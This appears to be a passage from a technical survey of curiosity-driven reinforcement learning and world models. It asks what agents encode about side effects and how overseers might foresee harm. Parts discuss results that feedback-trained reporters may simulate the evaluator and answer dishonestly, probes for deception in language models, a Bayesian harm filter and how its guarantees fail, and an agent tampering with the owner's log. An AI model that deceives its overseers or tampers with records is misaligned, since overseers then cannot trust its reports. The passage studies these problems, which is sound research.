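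Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent itself considers most probable. Their first result covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training in a way the agent can learn. In that case, any agent that earns the maximum reward under all conditions reproduces the evaluator's judgments and so is dishonest.

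Their main result covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. No method that gives feedback only on behavior can rule this out with certainty.

The theorem shows that a reporter may be dishonest, but it doesn't give the probability. Real training methods are more likely to find some solutions than others, for instance because they are simpler. Nobody has shown that this bias reliably leads to honest reporters. Friedl and colleagues also make the problem easier than it is by assuming that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. A robot's latent might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "spoiled".

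### Reading activations instead of answers

Since the theorem is about feedback on behavior, one response is to read the network's activations with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to pick out a fact from them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested probes on language models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. The researchers therefore knew that the models could answer correctly but didn't. According to a summary in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes in the middle layers often recovered knowledge that didn't depend on the final output.

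Later work supports the approach. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes for truth generalize reasonably well from limited supervision. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a probe for deception in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model, and the probe caught 87% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%.

These are good results, but they come from cases where researchers knew the right answer. Somebody still has to label the examples used to train such a probe. If a network represents both what is true and what people believe, and the two agree on every labeled example, the probe could have learned to detect either one. Language models also write out reasoning that an overseer can read, but that text is an output that training can shape.

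*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the evaluator instead. The language model learns to produce answers for evaluators of differing quality, and after training, users ask it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This might bring out knowledge that ordinary feedback suppresses. But it relies on the model generalizing correctly to an ideal evaluator, and Friedl and colleagues show that feedback can't guarantee this kind of generalization.

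Curiosity makes a reporter more valuable because a curious robot learns about parts of the building that the owner has never measured. It also makes the reporter harder to train, because the owner has the fewest reliable labels for those parts.

### A bound on harm from several world models

An overseer who can't trust a single forecast can consult several. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could go against that member, but a committee that acts on the highest prediction of harm can't underestimate the true risk. One absurdly pessimistic member could then block everything, so the method also considers how plausible each theory is.

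The overseer starts with a set of candidate world models and a *prior*, the weight each model has before any data comes in. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies a model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Each model also predicts the chance of harm from the action under consideration. Suppose three models of the cold store have reached these weights:

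| Candidate model | Weight | Predicted chance of spoilage |
|---|---|---|
| The insulation is good | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The insulation is worn | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| The cooling unit is failing | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The weighted average is 0.155, so a filter with a limit of 0.2 would let the robot leave the door open. Bengio and colleagues offer two more cautious rules. One multiplies each model's weight by its predicted probability of harm, then uses the prediction of the model with the largest product. The products here are 0.035, 0.075 and 0.045, so the rule uses the worn-insulation model's prediction of 0.30, and the filter rejects the action. With enough data, this prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof requires the observations to be independent and come from an unchanging source, which isn't the case for a robot whose behavior changes as it learns.

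The other rule allows for changing behavior. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. It then uses the highest prediction among those it keeps. With α = 0.1, it drops the failing-cooling-unit model, because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1, and gives 0.30. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three models and gives 0.90.

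Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than ε times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − ε this figure never falls below the true probability of harm. If each of the three models began with a weight of 1/3, the guaranteed minimum probability that the bound holds is nearly 88% when α is 0.04 and nearly 70% when α is 0.1.

The test of these rules used 10,000 runs of a simple game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown payoffs, and a payoff above a limit caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Even a filter that knew the true probabilities did badly when it allowed a 10% risk at each step, because an agent that takes such a risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at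 least one explosion. A robot that makes many trips per shift would need a much lower risk limit for each trip.

The guarantee fails if the true model isn't among the candidates. If every candidate is task-minimal, none predicts spoilage, so the highest prediction is zero. More generally, a filter can't distinguish two situations that its latent represents identically. Curiosity could help by supplying observations that tell the candidates apart, but the robot in the cold store learned about softened cartons by softening some, and Bengio and colleagues want their guarantee to work without potentially harmful exploration.

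The method also needs a source of information about which outcomes are harmful. In the proofs, harm is a yes-or-no variable that already has a probability under each model. Bengio and colleagues don't require a developer to write a formal rule, and they suggest that a description in ordinary language might do, but they leave building the source to future work. Without it, the models could all predict the same future temperature for the store and the filter would still have nothing to limit.

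The source can also be wrong. One model might define harm as spoiled stock, and another as spoilage recorded in the owner's log. As long as the log is accurate, no observation can favor either model. If the log fails, the data favor the second model, much as training on mistaken labels favors the human simulator. A low α keeps both models under consideration until the first failure, so the filter can block the first attempt to tamper with the log if the correct model counts tampering as a harm.

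### Which of the four conditions each result secures

| | The latent encodes the harm | Someone can predict it before the act | Something marks it as a harm | The mark has weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Yes, in effect, if the agent is skilled at goals about that outcome | Yes, within the error bound | No | No |
| Friedl and colleagues | Assumed | Not guaranteed if it depends on the agent's answers | Not addressed | No |
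| Bengio and colleagues | Assumed, since the true model must be a candidate | Yes, as an upper limit on the risk | Assumed | Supplied by the designer, as a limit on risk |

For Richens and colleagues, the first entry concerns only what the policy contains, since their proof doesn't locate the knowledge in a latent or show that the agent uses it to plan. The second entry is also weaker than it looks because the recovered model covers one step at a time. A forecast of spoilage several hours away has to combine many estimates, and their errors add up.

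None of the three results produces the mark. Richens and colleagues say that any two of the environment, the agent's goal and its policy can help determine the third. Their theorem uses the goal and the policy to recover the environment. An established method, inverse reinforcement learning, can infer the goal from the policy when the environment is known. For the crate-carrying robot without a penalty, perfect recovery would tell the overseer the chance of spoilage on every route and that the robot's goal is to deliver crates quickly. It would not reveal the owner's loss of 20, which is not part of the environment's rules or the robot's goal.

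## Experiments on which side effects curiosity makes an agent encode

Both readings assume that a curious robot's model includes the temperature of the cold store. Whether it does depends partly on how the designers measure surprise. Most curious agents predict *features*, a short list of numbers that a network computes from each observation, rather than the raw camera image. If the features leave out temperature, a warm store and a cold one produce the same numbers, and the robot earns no curiosity reward for learning how an open door affects the temperature.

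### Features that reveal the last action

Pathak and colleagues get their features by training a network to work backwards. It encodes two consecutive observations and guesses from the encodings which action the agent took in between, a task known as *inverse dynamics*. A forward model then predicts the next encoding from the current one and the action, and the curiosity reward is proportional to its squared error:

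reward = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is the encoding of the next observation, φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction of it, and η sets the scale.

These features are meant to ignore whatever has nothing to do with the agent. In a maze from the video game Doom, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, and the agent still learned to find the goal every time. An agent curious about raw pixels learned the same maze without the noise but did much worse with it. The noise carries no information about the agent's last action, so the features can omit it.

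The same training can produce features that omit the temperature of the cold store. Suppose that the robot acts once a second and that the store warms by 3.6 degrees an hour while the door is open. Between one observation and the next, the temperature rises by a thousandth of a degree, too little for the thermometer to show. The network has to work out whether the robot shut the door or walked on, and it can tell from the positions of the door and the robot's arm, so encoding the temperature wouldn't improve its guess. An hour later the robot may return to a store that is 3.6 degrees warmer, but if the features omit temperature, the warming adds nothing to the forward model's error and the robot gets no curiosity reward for it.

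Nothing in the training removes temperature from the features either, so they may encode it by accident. But if a robot learns about softened cartons because they surprise it, its features must encode the softening.

Pathak and colleagues' rule would keep the bird that the curtain startles, but training an inverse model need not, because the curtain's position is enough to identify the action. Burda and colleagues warn that features learned this way may leave out important things that the agent "cannot immediately affect". Immediate effects can also be hard to capture. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot arm pushing an object. An inverse model captures the arm easily, but capturing the object too is much harder unless the network also has to reconstruct the image.

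### Pixels, random features and embeddings

In their 2018 study of agents trained on curiosity alone, Burda and colleagues compared inverse-dynamics features with three alternatives. The first was raw pixels, which meant predicting the next image directly. The second was features from a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code that it can use to approximately rebuild the image. The third was random features, the outputs of a network whose random starting weights never change.

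The researchers wanted features to be compact, stable during training and sufficient, meaning that they contain all the important information. Sufficiency matters most for side effects. The researchers rated pixels and autoencoder features as sufficient, but gave inverse-dynamics and random features only a "maybe". They based these ratings on reasoning about the methods and did not check what the features contained.

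The experiments measured how well the agents scored in games. On eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., curiosity about pixels did badly throughout, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors. The autoencoder did better but was somewhat unstable. Across 48 Atari games, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in 55% of games. They also helped on two new Mario levels, one that looked like the training level and one with a night-time color scheme. Random features helped only on the level that looked like the training level.

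We can learn little about side effects from these scores, because features that omit every side effect could still produce a high score. The scores do suggest a trade-off between retaining side effects and exploring well, since the raw image includes any thermometer in view but was the worst basis for exploration.

Later designs often predict *embeddings*, encodings that the network learns during training. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses a single prediction objective to train the representation, the forward model and the exploration policy together. Because the network produces its own targets, it can make prediction easier by leaving information out of the embeddings. In the extreme case, known as collapse, it gives every image the same embedding and predicts perfectly.

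Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) show in *CF-JEPA* that visual distractions can stop this kind of model from encoding the arm it controls. They tested LeWM, a world model that predicts embeddings and has an extra training term to prevent collapse. Without distractions, it moved a thin simulated arm to its target in 86% of trials. When they trained and tested it with two colored rectangles sliding along the edges of the image, it succeeded in 7%. They then trained a decoder to redraw the scene from the latent, and the arm was missing. LeWM learned from a fixed set of recordings, not from curiosity, but a representation that can omit the robot's own arm could also omit a thermometer.

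Reconstructing the image is a partial remedy. Fu and colleagues trained three sizes of Dreamer, an agent whose world model learns by reconstructing images, to make a simulated cheetah run. Against a plain background, the smallest did almost as well as one with four times as many parameters. Against a complex background, all three did much worse, and larger models did better. The researchers conclude that the background used up most of the model's capacity. In some tests with video backgrounds, Dreamer's reconstructions lost the agent's outline. A thermometer needle that covers 20 pixels of a 224 × 224 image is 0.04% of the picture, so a model short of capacity can blur the needle with very little increase in reconstruction error.

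### Surprises that never wear off

The reward for prediction error shrinks as the model improves, except where outcomes are random. Suppose the reward is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual outcome. If a button switches a television to one of ten channels at random, even a perfect model gives each channel a probability of 0.1. The agent then earns about 2.3 for every press, however often it repeats it, and almost nothing for walking down a familiar corridor.

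Burda and colleagues put such a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The inverse-dynamics features that ignored white noise probably don't help here, because a channel change reveals the agent's last action.

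Changing the channel is itself a side effect, so a curious agent can use up time on a harmless but unpredictable side effect when it might have learned about a harmful one.

One solution is to reward disagreement among several forward models, as Plan2Explore does according to *Learning to See through Action* (2026). Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, instead gave the agent something else to predict. A fixed network f with random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce them. The agent's bonus is the remaining error:

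bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The correct answer for a given observation never changes, so the error falls as the agent sees more observations like it. A television with ten fixed channels stops attracting the agent once it has seen them all often enough.

The difference was large in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of linked rooms full of traps. Agents with this bonus reached an average score of 8,152, against 400 for similar agents whose bonus came from failing to predict the results of their actions. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so an agent standing near a doorway couldn't tell which room it would be in next. The lower-scoring agents ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

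Random network distillation improves exploration, but its predictor isn't a world model, because it receives no action and predicts nothing about the future. The method might send the robot into the warm store because the thermometer reading is unfamiliar, but another network would have to learn that the open door caused that reading.

The bonus also draws agents towards danger. After collecting the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest this is because such states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. An overseer benefits from a model that includes this experience, but the agent has to take the risk to get it.

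The size of the bonus is also hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the bonus isn't a count of visits, and that how fast it shrinks depends on training details. So an owner can't conclude from a small bonus that the robot has seen enough open doors to predict their effects.

### What the agent collects and what it keeps

Curiosity determines which experience the model trains on, and the *representation loss*, the error that the encoder learns to reduce, determines what the latent keeps from that experience. A robot can therefore fail to foresee spoilage in two ways. It might spend weeks with the door open but train its encoder only to infer its last action, so that its recordings contain the temperatures but its latent may not. Or it might reconstruct every image accurately, including the thermometer, but always shut the door, so that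 it can encode the current temperature but has never seen the store warm up.

The second failure is harder to repair. An engineer can retrain an encoder on old recordings with a different loss, but no loss can recover an event the robot never recorded. Somebody would have to supply the missing data or let the robot open the door.

The exploration objective and the representation loss aren't always independent influences on what an agent encodes. In Pathak and colleagues' design, the inverse-dynamics features also define what counts as surprising, so the agent has no incentive to look for anything those features leave out. Keller and colleagues combined 24 exploration objectives with three representation losses, and they recommend designing the objective and the loss together.

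### Methods that discard what the reward ignores

Several research groups have tried to stop world models from wasting capacity on distractions. Whether a model still encodes side effects depends on whether the method defines a distraction as something that doesn't affect the reward or something the agent can't affect.

Task Informed Abstractions, a method from Fu and colleagues, uses reward to define what is relevant to the task. It trains two models that together reconstruct the image. The task model learns to predict the reward, and training penalizes the distractor model for containing anything that predicts the reward. The agent plans with the task model alone. Side effects are still encoded in the distractor model, where an overseer could look for them, but a penalty computed from the task model's forecasts would not count them.

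Even the distractor model might not forecast side effects. Fu and colleagues assume that, given the agent's actions, each half of the world changes independently of the other. In the cold store, the door's position belongs in the task model because the door can block the robot's way, but the temperature belongs in the distractor model. The temperature depends on the door, yet the distractor model can't use the task model's record of the door to predict it. The distractor model could keep its own record, but the penalty discourages this if the door's position helps to predict deliveries.

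Denoised MDPs, the method by Wang and colleagues that discards the bird, removes side effects by design. In a comparison on their project page, it identifies all the noise factors in RoboDesk, a simulated desk environment, while Task Informed Abstractions removes none. This is a success by the designers' standard, but the better the method works, the less information about side effects its latent provides for an impact penalty.

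Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, use rewards in a less direct way. Part of their training places two states close together if they lead to similar rewards. The distance between states i and j is

d(i, j) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| + γ · E[d(i′, j′)]

where i′ and j′ are the states that follow. If the robot delivers crates equally fast from a warm store and a cold one, the rewards never differ and the distance is zero. This part of the training then encourages the encoder to treat the two stores as the same. Another part asks the model to fill in the latent features of partly hidden images, which might preserve some of the difference. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method "may not recover the full endogenous dynamics", meaning everything that the agent can influence.

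Two papers from October 2026 describe methods that are more likely to preserve side effects. CausalDreamer, by Jha and colleagues, starts with a video model whose encoder is already trained and rearranges its latent into four groups, one for each combination of control and reward, so side effects have their own group. Together, the four groups must be able to rebuild the original latent, so a side effect that the video encoder captured should remain somewhere in them.

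Jha and colleagues tested the separation by changing only the background of two simulated tasks. In CausalDreamer, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the latent fell in the groups that the reward ignores, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original latent. But the agent can't affect the background, so this isn't a test of side effects. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the controllable groups capture what the agent's actions do.

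The researchers also list as a limitation that the dynamics model uses the action to predict all four groups, including the supposedly uncontrollable ones. This may be an advantage for slow side effects. If the temperature ends up in the wrong group, the model can still learn that it depends on what the robot did to the door. The stricter version they propose as a next step would prevent the model from learning this.

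Byrd and colleagues ignore reward. Their model, CF-JEPA, splits its latent into a controllable part and an uncontrollable part. Training requires that a network can infer the last action from the controllable part, and it penalizes the uncontrollable part for revealing that action. Only the prediction of the controllable part depends on the action, and the agent plans with that part alone. With two moving rectangles in the image, CF-JEPA reached the target with the thin arm in 48% of trials, compared with 7% for LeWM.

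An immediate side effect can stay in the controllable part even if it doesn't affect the reward, but a slow one could easily end up in the uncontrollable part. The store's temperature, for example, is almost no help in inferring the robot's last action, so the model can move it there without penalty. The model might then encode the store's warming accurately but forecast the same temperature whether or not the robot shuts the door. This would meet the condition that the latent encodes the harm, but not the condition that the model predicts it before the act.

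One experiment suggests that such misplacement happens. In a task where the agent pushes a block, CF-JEPA succeeded in 78% of trials without distractions and 87% with them. Byrd and colleagues suspect that, because the plain scene contained nothing uncontrollable, training filled the uncontrollable part with information about the block. Probes of the controllable part support this. Training with distractions raised the share of variation that the probes could explain by 0.10 for the block's position and 0.07 for its angle. Pushing the block was the task itself, so the result is only indirect evidence about side effects.

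*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) defines irrelevance in a way that suits side effects better. Its model discards whatever happens regardless of the agent's action and keeps what differs between actions. In training, a simulator copies the current state once for each possible first action and runs all the copies with the same random events and the same later actions. The model learns how much each outcome differs from the average.

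Suppose the robot acts once a minute. After 12 minutes, the store would be at 4.72 degrees with the door open and 4 degrees with it shut. A fault in the cooling unit then adds half a degree to both, giving 5.22 and 4.5. The average is 4.86, so the effects of the two choices are +0.36 and −0.36, the same as without the fault. The actual method sums discounted outcomes over all steps, but the fault cancels in the same way.

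The model is trained without rewards, so the designer can later add a penalty on temperature without retraining it. Chen and colleagues tested this in simulated environments, including a walking body and a swinging pole, with 64 irrelevant signals added. The model ranked actions under new rewards better than models that predict the whole future did. This test comes closer than the others to checking for side effects, because the new rewards depended on consequences that no training reward had singled out. But the comparison covered only 12 steps, so spoilage several hours later would be outside its range, and the temperature has to be among the features that the designer chose to track.

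In the table, "measured" means researchers tested what the model retained or could forecast, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the training works.

| Training objective | Side effects it tends to keep or lose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the last action | Keeps immediate effects that reveal the action; may lose slow ones | Inferred |
| Predict fixed random features | Keeps whatever the random network happens to preserve | Inferred |
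| Reconstruct the image | Keeps large visible effects; may lose small ones in a busy scene | Inferred, from the measured loss of an agent's outline |
| Predict embeddings | May lose any effect if the latent collapses | Inferred, from the measured loss of a robot arm |
| Task Informed Abstractions | Keeps them only in a model that the agent doesn't plan with | Inferred |
| Denoised MDPs | Loses them by design | Inferred |
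| CausalDreamer | Keeps those that its video encoder captured | Inferred; measured only for backgrounds |
| CF-JEPA | Keeps immediate effects; may misplace slow ones | Inferred; partial misplacement measured for a pushed block |
| Counterfactual Quotient Models | Keeps effects on the chosen features within 12 steps | Measured in simulation |
| Counterfactual Quotient Models | Loses effects that appear only later | Inferred |

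## Experiments on what a curiosity-trained agent can reach

If a robot's latent state encodes the temperature of the cold store, an overseer can inspect that information, but the robot can also use it to plan. Most experiments have tested planning. Researchers let an agent explore without a task, then give it a reward it has never seen and measure how much of that reward it earns. A high score means the agent could reach the new goal using what it had already learned.

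### Plan2Explore

Plan2Explore, the agent presented in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, learns in a loop:

1. It trains a world model on all the images and actions it has recorded, starting with a few episodes of random movement.
2. It trains five small extra networks on the same recordings. Each takes the current latent and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next image.
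3. It trains an exploration policy on imagined rollouts. The reward for each imagined step is the amount by which the five predictions disagree.
4. It follows this policy in the real environment, adds the results to its recordings and starts again.

The disagreement is the variance of the predictions:

D = Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average prediction. Suppose the five networks predict that the store will be at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 degrees. The average is 6 and D is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. Once the networks have trained on enough open doors, they all predict about the same temperature and D is close to 0. The same happens if the outcome is random, because each network learns to predict the average outcome. A television with random channels therefore eventually stops attracting the agent.

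Training in imagination lets the agent seek out states it has never visited. It can go through a door because the networks make different predictions about what happens several steps later. An ordinary prediction error can be calculated only after the agent has seen the result. In some tasks, planning ahead makes a large difference. When the researchers limited the agent to planning one step beyond its recordings, it scored 9 at making a simulated cheetah run, compared with 784 for the full version, out of a maximum of about 1,000.

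After exploration, the researchers supply a reward function. The agent labels its old recordings with this reward, learns to predict the reward from the latent and trains a new policy entirely in imagination. It gets no further experience before the test. The table gives the agents' average scores on 20 simulated control tasks, which they perform from camera images.

| How the agent collected its experience | Average score |
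|---|---|
| Random actions | 342 |
| Curiosity about prediction error | 489 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 |
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | 695 |

Plan2Explore earned 81% as much reward as Dreamer, an agent that had known the task from the start. It beat Dreamer at hopping, 433 to 337, but scored only 67 to Dreamer's 438 on the harder of two reaching tasks. Newer agents have since improved on these 2020 results.

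A test with the cheetah shows the difference between what an agent can reach and what is physically possible. The researchers trained Dreamer only to run forward, then used its experience to train policies for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. These policies did about as well as ones trained on random exploration, and Plan2Explore did better on all three tasks. Both agents controlled the same body, but Dreamer hadn't learned enough about the other movements to plan them.

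*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that in a small environment, an agent can explore in a single phase and then compute a policy within ε of the best possible for any reward function. If the environment has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the exploration takes a number of episodes proportional to S²A/ε² times a polynomial in H, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of episodes doesn't increase with the number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the results of the last.

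"Any reward function" includes one that rewards the robot for each spoiled carton and one that subtracts a spoilage penalty from the original delivery reward. With the second, an owner who thinks of spoilage only after the exploration phase can still get a careful robot. The theorem therefore supports both readings. It doesn't cover models that use neural networks to generalize across states, which the paper leaves to future work.

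### Twenty-four ways to explore

Plan2Explore uses only one kind of curiosity. Keller and colleagues compared 24 exploration rewards in agents based on a newer version of Dreamer. They sort the rewards into three families:

| Family | Number | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 9 | Bad predictions, uncertainty or progress in predicting |
| Entropy | 4 | Visiting states that are rare in past experience |
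| Competency | 11 | Producing outcomes that reliably differ depending on what the agent chose to do |

The curiosity and entropy rewards both fit this reference's broader definition of a curiosity objective. The competency rewards are about control.

The researchers tested these rewards with three ways of training the latent: reconstructing the observation, predicting the encoding of the next observation, and matching the encoding of the current one. The exploration reward changed the world model only through the data the agent collected, and the task reward didn't affect it at all before the first test. Any difference in score between two agents with the same type of latent therefore probably came from the data they collected.

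In the first test, the agents explored for a million steps and then each received one of 25 control tasks. They observed joint positions and similar measurements instead of camera images, and all used the reconstruction loss. With many of the exploration rewards, the agents scored as high as an agent trained on the task itself.

The results were much weaker in Craftax, a game in which players gather resources and craft tools. After five million steps of exploration from images, the best agent, whose exploration reward was simple prediction error, reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Many entropy and competency rewards were no more useful than random actions. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the way the game's achievements build on one another, which requires longer plans and a better memory. Learning from images doesn't explain the gap alone, since agents that learned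 from images did well at walking and running.

The researchers also tested whether experience gathered in one setting could be used to learn other goals there. Agents explored a simulated walker's standing environment, and that experience was then used to train separate policies for standing, walking and running. Curiosity rewards gave the best transfer overall, while competency rewards did badly with images.

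Transfer was less consistent with a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. One agent, which explored with random network distillation, always succeeded at the microwave task. None of the agents could solve the hinged cabinet task, and only one succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of trials. Gaps in a robot's knowledge can prevent harm as well as useful work. A robot that can't plan to use a burner can't plan to misuse it, though it could still turn it on by accident.

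Some agents then practiced the new task. The best result in Craftax came from Never Give Up, an exploration reward that combines novelty within the current episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice, this agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch, which would have needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well. But the curious agent had already explored for five million steps, so it needed more experience in total. Exploration on this scale reduces total experience only if the model is reused for several goals.

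Another experiment suggests that some plans work only in the agent's model. Keller and colleagues trained policies for longer in a fixed model before letting them practice. In Craftax, the extra training improved the initial score up to a point but made the agents worse at learning from practice. The researchers suspect that the model predicted familiar situations well but not the transitions needed to progress further. Harmful plans could fail for the same reason.

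All these tests measured reward or success at the chosen task. An arm that reached the light switch by knocking over the kettle would still have succeeded. The results show that curiosity often makes new goals reachable, but not what else changes when an agent pursues them.

### Attaching a harmful goal

The ability to run backward is evidence of what an agent can reach, but it is harmless. The important question for the second reading is whether exploration also makes harmful behavior reachable. Research on *skill discovery*, in which agents learn many distinguishable behaviors without a task, gives some indirect evidence.

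*Do's and Don'ts* (2024) describes an experiment in which the left half of an environment was labeled hazardous and the right half safe. METRA, an existing skill-discovery method, tried to cover both halves, because the hazard was only a label and METRA's objective did not distinguish between them. A version that also learned from videos of desirable and undesirable behavior stayed mostly on the safe side.

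The same problem occurs with movements. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and Preuss (2025) describe a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in all directions because this made its skills more diverse. After they adjusted the exploration reward using behavior scores from large pretrained models, the cheetah stopped rolling and flipping. On physical robots, a fall can cause damage. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents a system that learns skills on a real robot, with a separate safety constraint to rule out skills like falling.

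*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) comes closest to testing a harmful goal. Its training reward includes a term for human preferences, multiplied by a number α. With a negative α, the same method could discover skills contrary to human values, so the researchers recommend keeping α positive. This agrees with the second reading, although the paper mentions the finding only in a discussion of possible social impacts.

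Harmful experience can also help train a safeguard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses an exploration reward to generate behavior that reaches goals and behavior that violates safety constraints. A separate model then learns from the violations to predict when a constraint is about to be broken. Training this model requires examples of the agent violating constraints, and something else still has to label them.

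### Deaths on ice and lava

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) measured harm during exploration. Their agents moved around a grid containing walls, slippery ice and lava. Entering the lava killed an agent and ended the episode. To leave the starting corner, an agent had to pass through a gap between walls and lava. It could then reach a larger area by a short route over ice or a longer, more reliable one.

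The agents had no task. Some received a reward for *information gain*, meaning how much an observation improves the agent's model. Others received a reward for *empowerment*, a measure of how much control the agent has over what happens next:

empowerment(s) = max over ω of I(S′; A | s)

I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all ways ω of choosing actions. If the agent's three actions (moving forward, turning left and turning right) reliably lead to three different states, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the agent slides at random regardless of its action, its empowerment is 0.

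The first experiment used a simple agent that counted how often each action led to each state. It ran five times with each reward, for 10,000 steps each time. With information gain, the agent discovered the most states, but it often died by slipping from the ice into the lava. It kept returning to the ice, trying to predict outcomes that were random. With empowerment, it never died but never left its starting state. With the two rewards added together, it explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it had no control there. This gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

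The second experiment used Dreamer, which had to learn its own latent representation from images, and ran for a million steps. With empowerment, the agent explored the starting room but didn't get through the gap. Summing the two rewards helped again, but less clearly.

None of these exploration rewards penalized death. The empowerment agent avoided lava because it preferred places where it had predictable control. In the video games described earlier, curious agents avoided death because it sent them back to a familiar place. On this grid, an agent seeking information often died because the lava was next to something unpredictable. Whether a curious agent looks careful therefore depends on the environment's layout.

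Empowerment also protects only the agent's own control. The cold-store robot can move as freely in a warm store as in a cold one, so empowerment gives it no reason to shut the door. An agent's death harms the agent and its owner, but these experiments didn't measure damage to anything else.

Caution during exploration didn't always make the agents less useful later. Mantiuk and colleagues also let Dreamer explore simpler grids, then gave it task rewards in new layouts. Information gain worked well in predictable environments, while empowerment worked better in random ones. In one environment, the information-seeking agent spent so much time on randomly moving walls that it rarely reached the goal.

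### Why endless exploration meets every trap

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that some kinds of exploration eventually lead to any disaster that remains possible. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake reversible. The assumption fails when a change is permanent, as when food spoils. The theorem about recovering a world model from an agent's choices makes the same assumption, and many simulations similarly undo mistakes by resetting after each episode.

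The proof is about agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In any environment a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward must approach the best it could still achieve from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because no other policy would do better from inside the trap.

Suppose such an agent has endless opportunities to leave the cold-store door open overnight but does so only ten times. Its experience can't rule out an environment that has behaved identically so far but would give the maximum reward forever after the eleventh time. If the agent never leaves the door open again, it isn't optimal in that environment. It must therefore keep leaving the door open, and the same argument applies to every other plan it has endless opportunities to carry out. The argument assumes that the real environment doesn't already offer nearly maximal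 reward forever, since the agent would then have nothing better to look for.

Now suppose that each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing some event. The probability that the event still hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.01, this probability is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000, and it falls toward zero as the number of attempts grows. So with probability 1, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its other abilities too.

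The theorem applies to any event, including the loss of all the food in the store. The owner would benefit if this event became inaccessible, for instance because someone fitted a self-closing door.

The result doesn't mean that every curious robot will ruin its store. The cold-store robot explored for a limited time before going to work, and it wasn't guaranteed to be optimal in every possible environment. An agent can also have good reasons to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe one that can take a reward of 0.5 at every step or try a second action. The second action has a 50% chance of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, which is better than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a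 reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent does better to take the 0.5 and stop experimenting.

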